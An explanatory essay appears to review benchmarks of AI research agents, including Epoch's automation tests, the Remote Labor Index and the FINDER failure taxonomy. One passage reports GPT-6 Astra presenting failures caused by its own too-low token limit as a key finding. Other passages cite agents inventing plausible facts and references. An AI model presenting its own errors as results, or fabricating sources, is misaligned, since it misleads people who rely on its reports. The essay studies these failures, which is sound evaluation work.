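Ho argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because testers want to grade them automatically. To get closer to real work, Ho accepts some loss of rigour. Ho's main example is GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Those small effects are only moderate evidence against the benchmark, since firms can take years to adopt a tool that works.

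By October, Epoch had a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe it in *The Epoch Brief* as 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

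*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores work by the share of rubric items it meets. The items are those Epoch would use to evaluate an employee's work, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

### An average of 82% and no finished task

In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong notes that these two models are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, a record at the time. A buyer who relied on the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful.

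The October test had only 11 tasks, so its 17-point gap is decent evidence that Fable 5.2 does Epoch's work better, but weak evidence of how much better. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error would be 20/√11, or about 6 points, and the gap would be fairly convincing. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points, and chance could just about explain the gap.

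A model can average 82% and never meet the standard, because a task passes only if the work meets every item. If a rubric had 20 items and a model met each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 only 2% of the time (0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02). It would need about 97% on each item for an even chance. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true odds of meeting every item are probably better than this.

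Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the job, because it may have met the easier items. In October, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. Such work can still be useful, but someone has to find and fix each mistake, and Ho's experience with the article shows that fixing can take longer than starting again.

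The best result in November was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not an employee. This fits the October results, in which the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

The way Epoch chose the tasks also partly explains why no model passed any of them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, its tests may continue to show no passes even as models take over more of the work.

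AI agents have met a similar standard on some projects in the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's freelance work with that of a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. The projects include architecture, animation and audio, so the result is weak evidence of how well agents do research. But the share of acceptable results is more directly useful to a buyer than an average rubric score.

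### Which failures other tests would catch

Hong found four weaknesses in the research tasks. The table compares them with what a rubric and a citation audit could detect in a finished report:

| Weakness | Would a rubric catch it? | Would a citation audit catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing existing ideas | Only if the grader knows the earlier work | No |
| Relying on first attempts | Only through mistakes left in the report | Only if those mistakes affect citations |
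| Missing the key findings | Yes, if the rubric's author knows them | No |
| Preferring its own output to better human work | No | No |

A citation audit might even give a higher score to unoriginal work, because an already published idea is easy to support with a source. A lack of originality can make a report worthless to a research group, but it hardly matters to the planner, since the best advice available may be to copy another city's successful bus plan.

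In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) measured originality without relying on a grader's taste. They asked models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's performance gains, although the models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test used only one paper for comparison, and few research questions have a result that a program can measure.

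An unchecked first attempt can pass both kinds of test. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This finding would have passed a citation audit, because the figure was accurate and came from the agent's own experiment, and it would have earned credit on a rubric item such as "reports how many runs failed." To find the error, someone had to ask why the runs failed, as a researcher who planned to use the result naturally would.

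Rubrics are better at catching a missing key finding, but nobody can write a rubric item for the finding of a study that hasn't been done yet. A report also gets full credit on a yes-or-no item if it mentions the finding only in passing on page 18, even though a busy reader needs it at the top.

The models' preference for their own output is a fault in their judgement, so a test of finished reports can't measure it directly. It still affects the reports, because an agent that overrates its draft has little reason to improve it. This might help explain why the models relied on their first attempts, though the two weaknesses could have separate causes. The same preference is a concern when a model is used as an automated judge.

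### The price of asking the user

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that grading by hand takes much more work than most benchmarks require. This limits the number of tasks and attempts. The scores also reflect one organisation's taste. In October, Fable 5.1 made a chart that Epoch considered cluttered, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Most readers would probably agree with Epoch, but a trading firm might want the extra detail. Ho points out that jobs vary widely and suggests that people in other fields run similar tests.

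Graders may also know whose work they are looking at. An employee could easily recognise a colleague's chart, and people judging whether a machine can do their job have a stake in the result. Removing names and mixing in new work by employees would reduce this problem. Grading the employees' work would also show how often they meet the standard themselves, and it is hard to know how demanding 100% is without that information.

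Outsiders can't rerun the test because the tasks are private, which helps keep them out of training data. But one of Ho's original tasks was to write an article that Epoch had already published, and an agent with web access could find it online. Old assignments are convenient because the grader already has a good answer for comparison, but they need the same precautions against leaks as a public benchmark.

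Epoch's results are also harder for the planner to use because Epoch tested models in a general workspace, not in the deep-research products that people buy. A different scaffold could change the results a good deal, as Perplexity's probably did for Claude on *DRACO*. Several of the tasks, such as graphic design, also have little to do with web research. The planner could still copy the method by giving each product a few past requests and grading the reports as if a consultant had sent them.

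### FINDER: failures in about 1,000 reports

Epoch's tasks are too few to show how common each kind of failure is. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who work for Oppo, collected about 1,000 reports to find out in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* Their results date from December 2025, so they describe older versions of the products.

Their benchmark, FINDER, uses the 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Seven experts expanded the requests with instructions on length, scope and format, and wrote five checklist items for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then helped remove unclear or irrelevant items, which left 419. The researchers also used agents' work on these tasks to build DEFT, a list of 14 kinds of failure:

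1. Five language models from different companies wrote an analysis of what went wrong in each agent's work and labelled the failures. They added a new label only when no existing one fitted.
2. Software found labels with similar meanings, a language model merged them where appropriate, and the researchers dropped rare ones. This left 51.
3. Over three rounds, the researchers combined the labels into 14 categories. In each round, three experts independently classified a sample of 24 or 54 records, then spent about five hours resolving their disagreements.
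4. The researchers sorted the categories into three groups: reasoning, retrieval and generation.
5. They classified 36 records from two agents that they had not used in building the list, and found no failure that needed a new category.

The method starts from examples instead of a theory of how agents fail, which makes it less likely that the researchers found only what they expected. But because models wrote the first labels, the list may omit faults that models don't detect. The list has no category for unoriginal ideas or for choosing the wrong main finding, although "lack of analytical depth" could cover some of these cases.

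Generation accounted for 38.76% of failures, retrieval for 33.10% and reasoning for 28.14%. Six categories made up about three-quarters of the total:

| Failure | Group | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing plausible facts, methods or references | Generation | 18.95% |
| Gathering too little outside information | Retrieval | 16.30% |
| Analysing too superficially | Reasoning | 11.09% |
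| Departing from the requested content or format | Generation | 10.73% |
| Misunderstanding the request | Reasoning | 10.55% |
| Failing to verify information | Retrieval | 8.72% |

A citation audit should catch an invented reference, but it would miss an invented method with no citation. The groups are based on where a failure appeared, which isn't always where it began. The researchers found that poor retrieval and invented content tended to occur together, so better searching might prevent some failures they classified under generation.

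They conclude that agents struggle with combining evidence, verifying it and adapting their plans, not with understanding the task. Their figures only partly support this. Misunderstanding the request was more common than failing to verify information (8.72%), rigid planning (5.60%) or failing to integrate information (2.91%), but less common than the three combined.

The overall shares also hide differences between products. FINDER converts the number of errors *E* on 100 tasks into a score of 100 × cos(*E*/100 × 90°), and reversing the formula recovers the number of errors:

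| Product in 2025 | Reasoning errors | Retrieval errors | Generation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 47 | 74 | 71 |
| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini) | 23 | 46 | 70 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 66 | 59 | 80 |

Retrieval was as much of a problem as generation for the o3 version, but not for the o4-mini version. The cosine formula makes a moderate number of errors look small, since 20 errors still give a score of 95. The table omits Gemini because its published scores are inconsistent. Its three group scores average 92.3, but the paper reports 72.89.

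Four experts checked how well Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the failures of two agents. Agreement on the three broad groups of failures was high, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This doesn't show that the 14 narrower categories are equally reliable.

FINDER also used the two scoring methods from DeepResearch Bench. On one of them, FACT, Perplexity's citation accuracy was 5.25%, down from about 90% in the original test. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the more demanding requests lowered citation scores, but a change in the product or a fault in how the testers collected its citations probably also contributed to a drop this large.

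The checklist results differ sharply from the RACE scores. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent, had the lowest RACE score, 30.06, but passed 67.54% of its checklist items, more than Gemini, which had the highest RACE score. MiroFlow, another open-source agent, passed 72% of the items in English and 55% in Chinese, although its RACE scores in the two languages were less than a point apart. The checklist has only about four items per task, so it can confirm that a report contains a few requested features but does not measure most of the report's quality.
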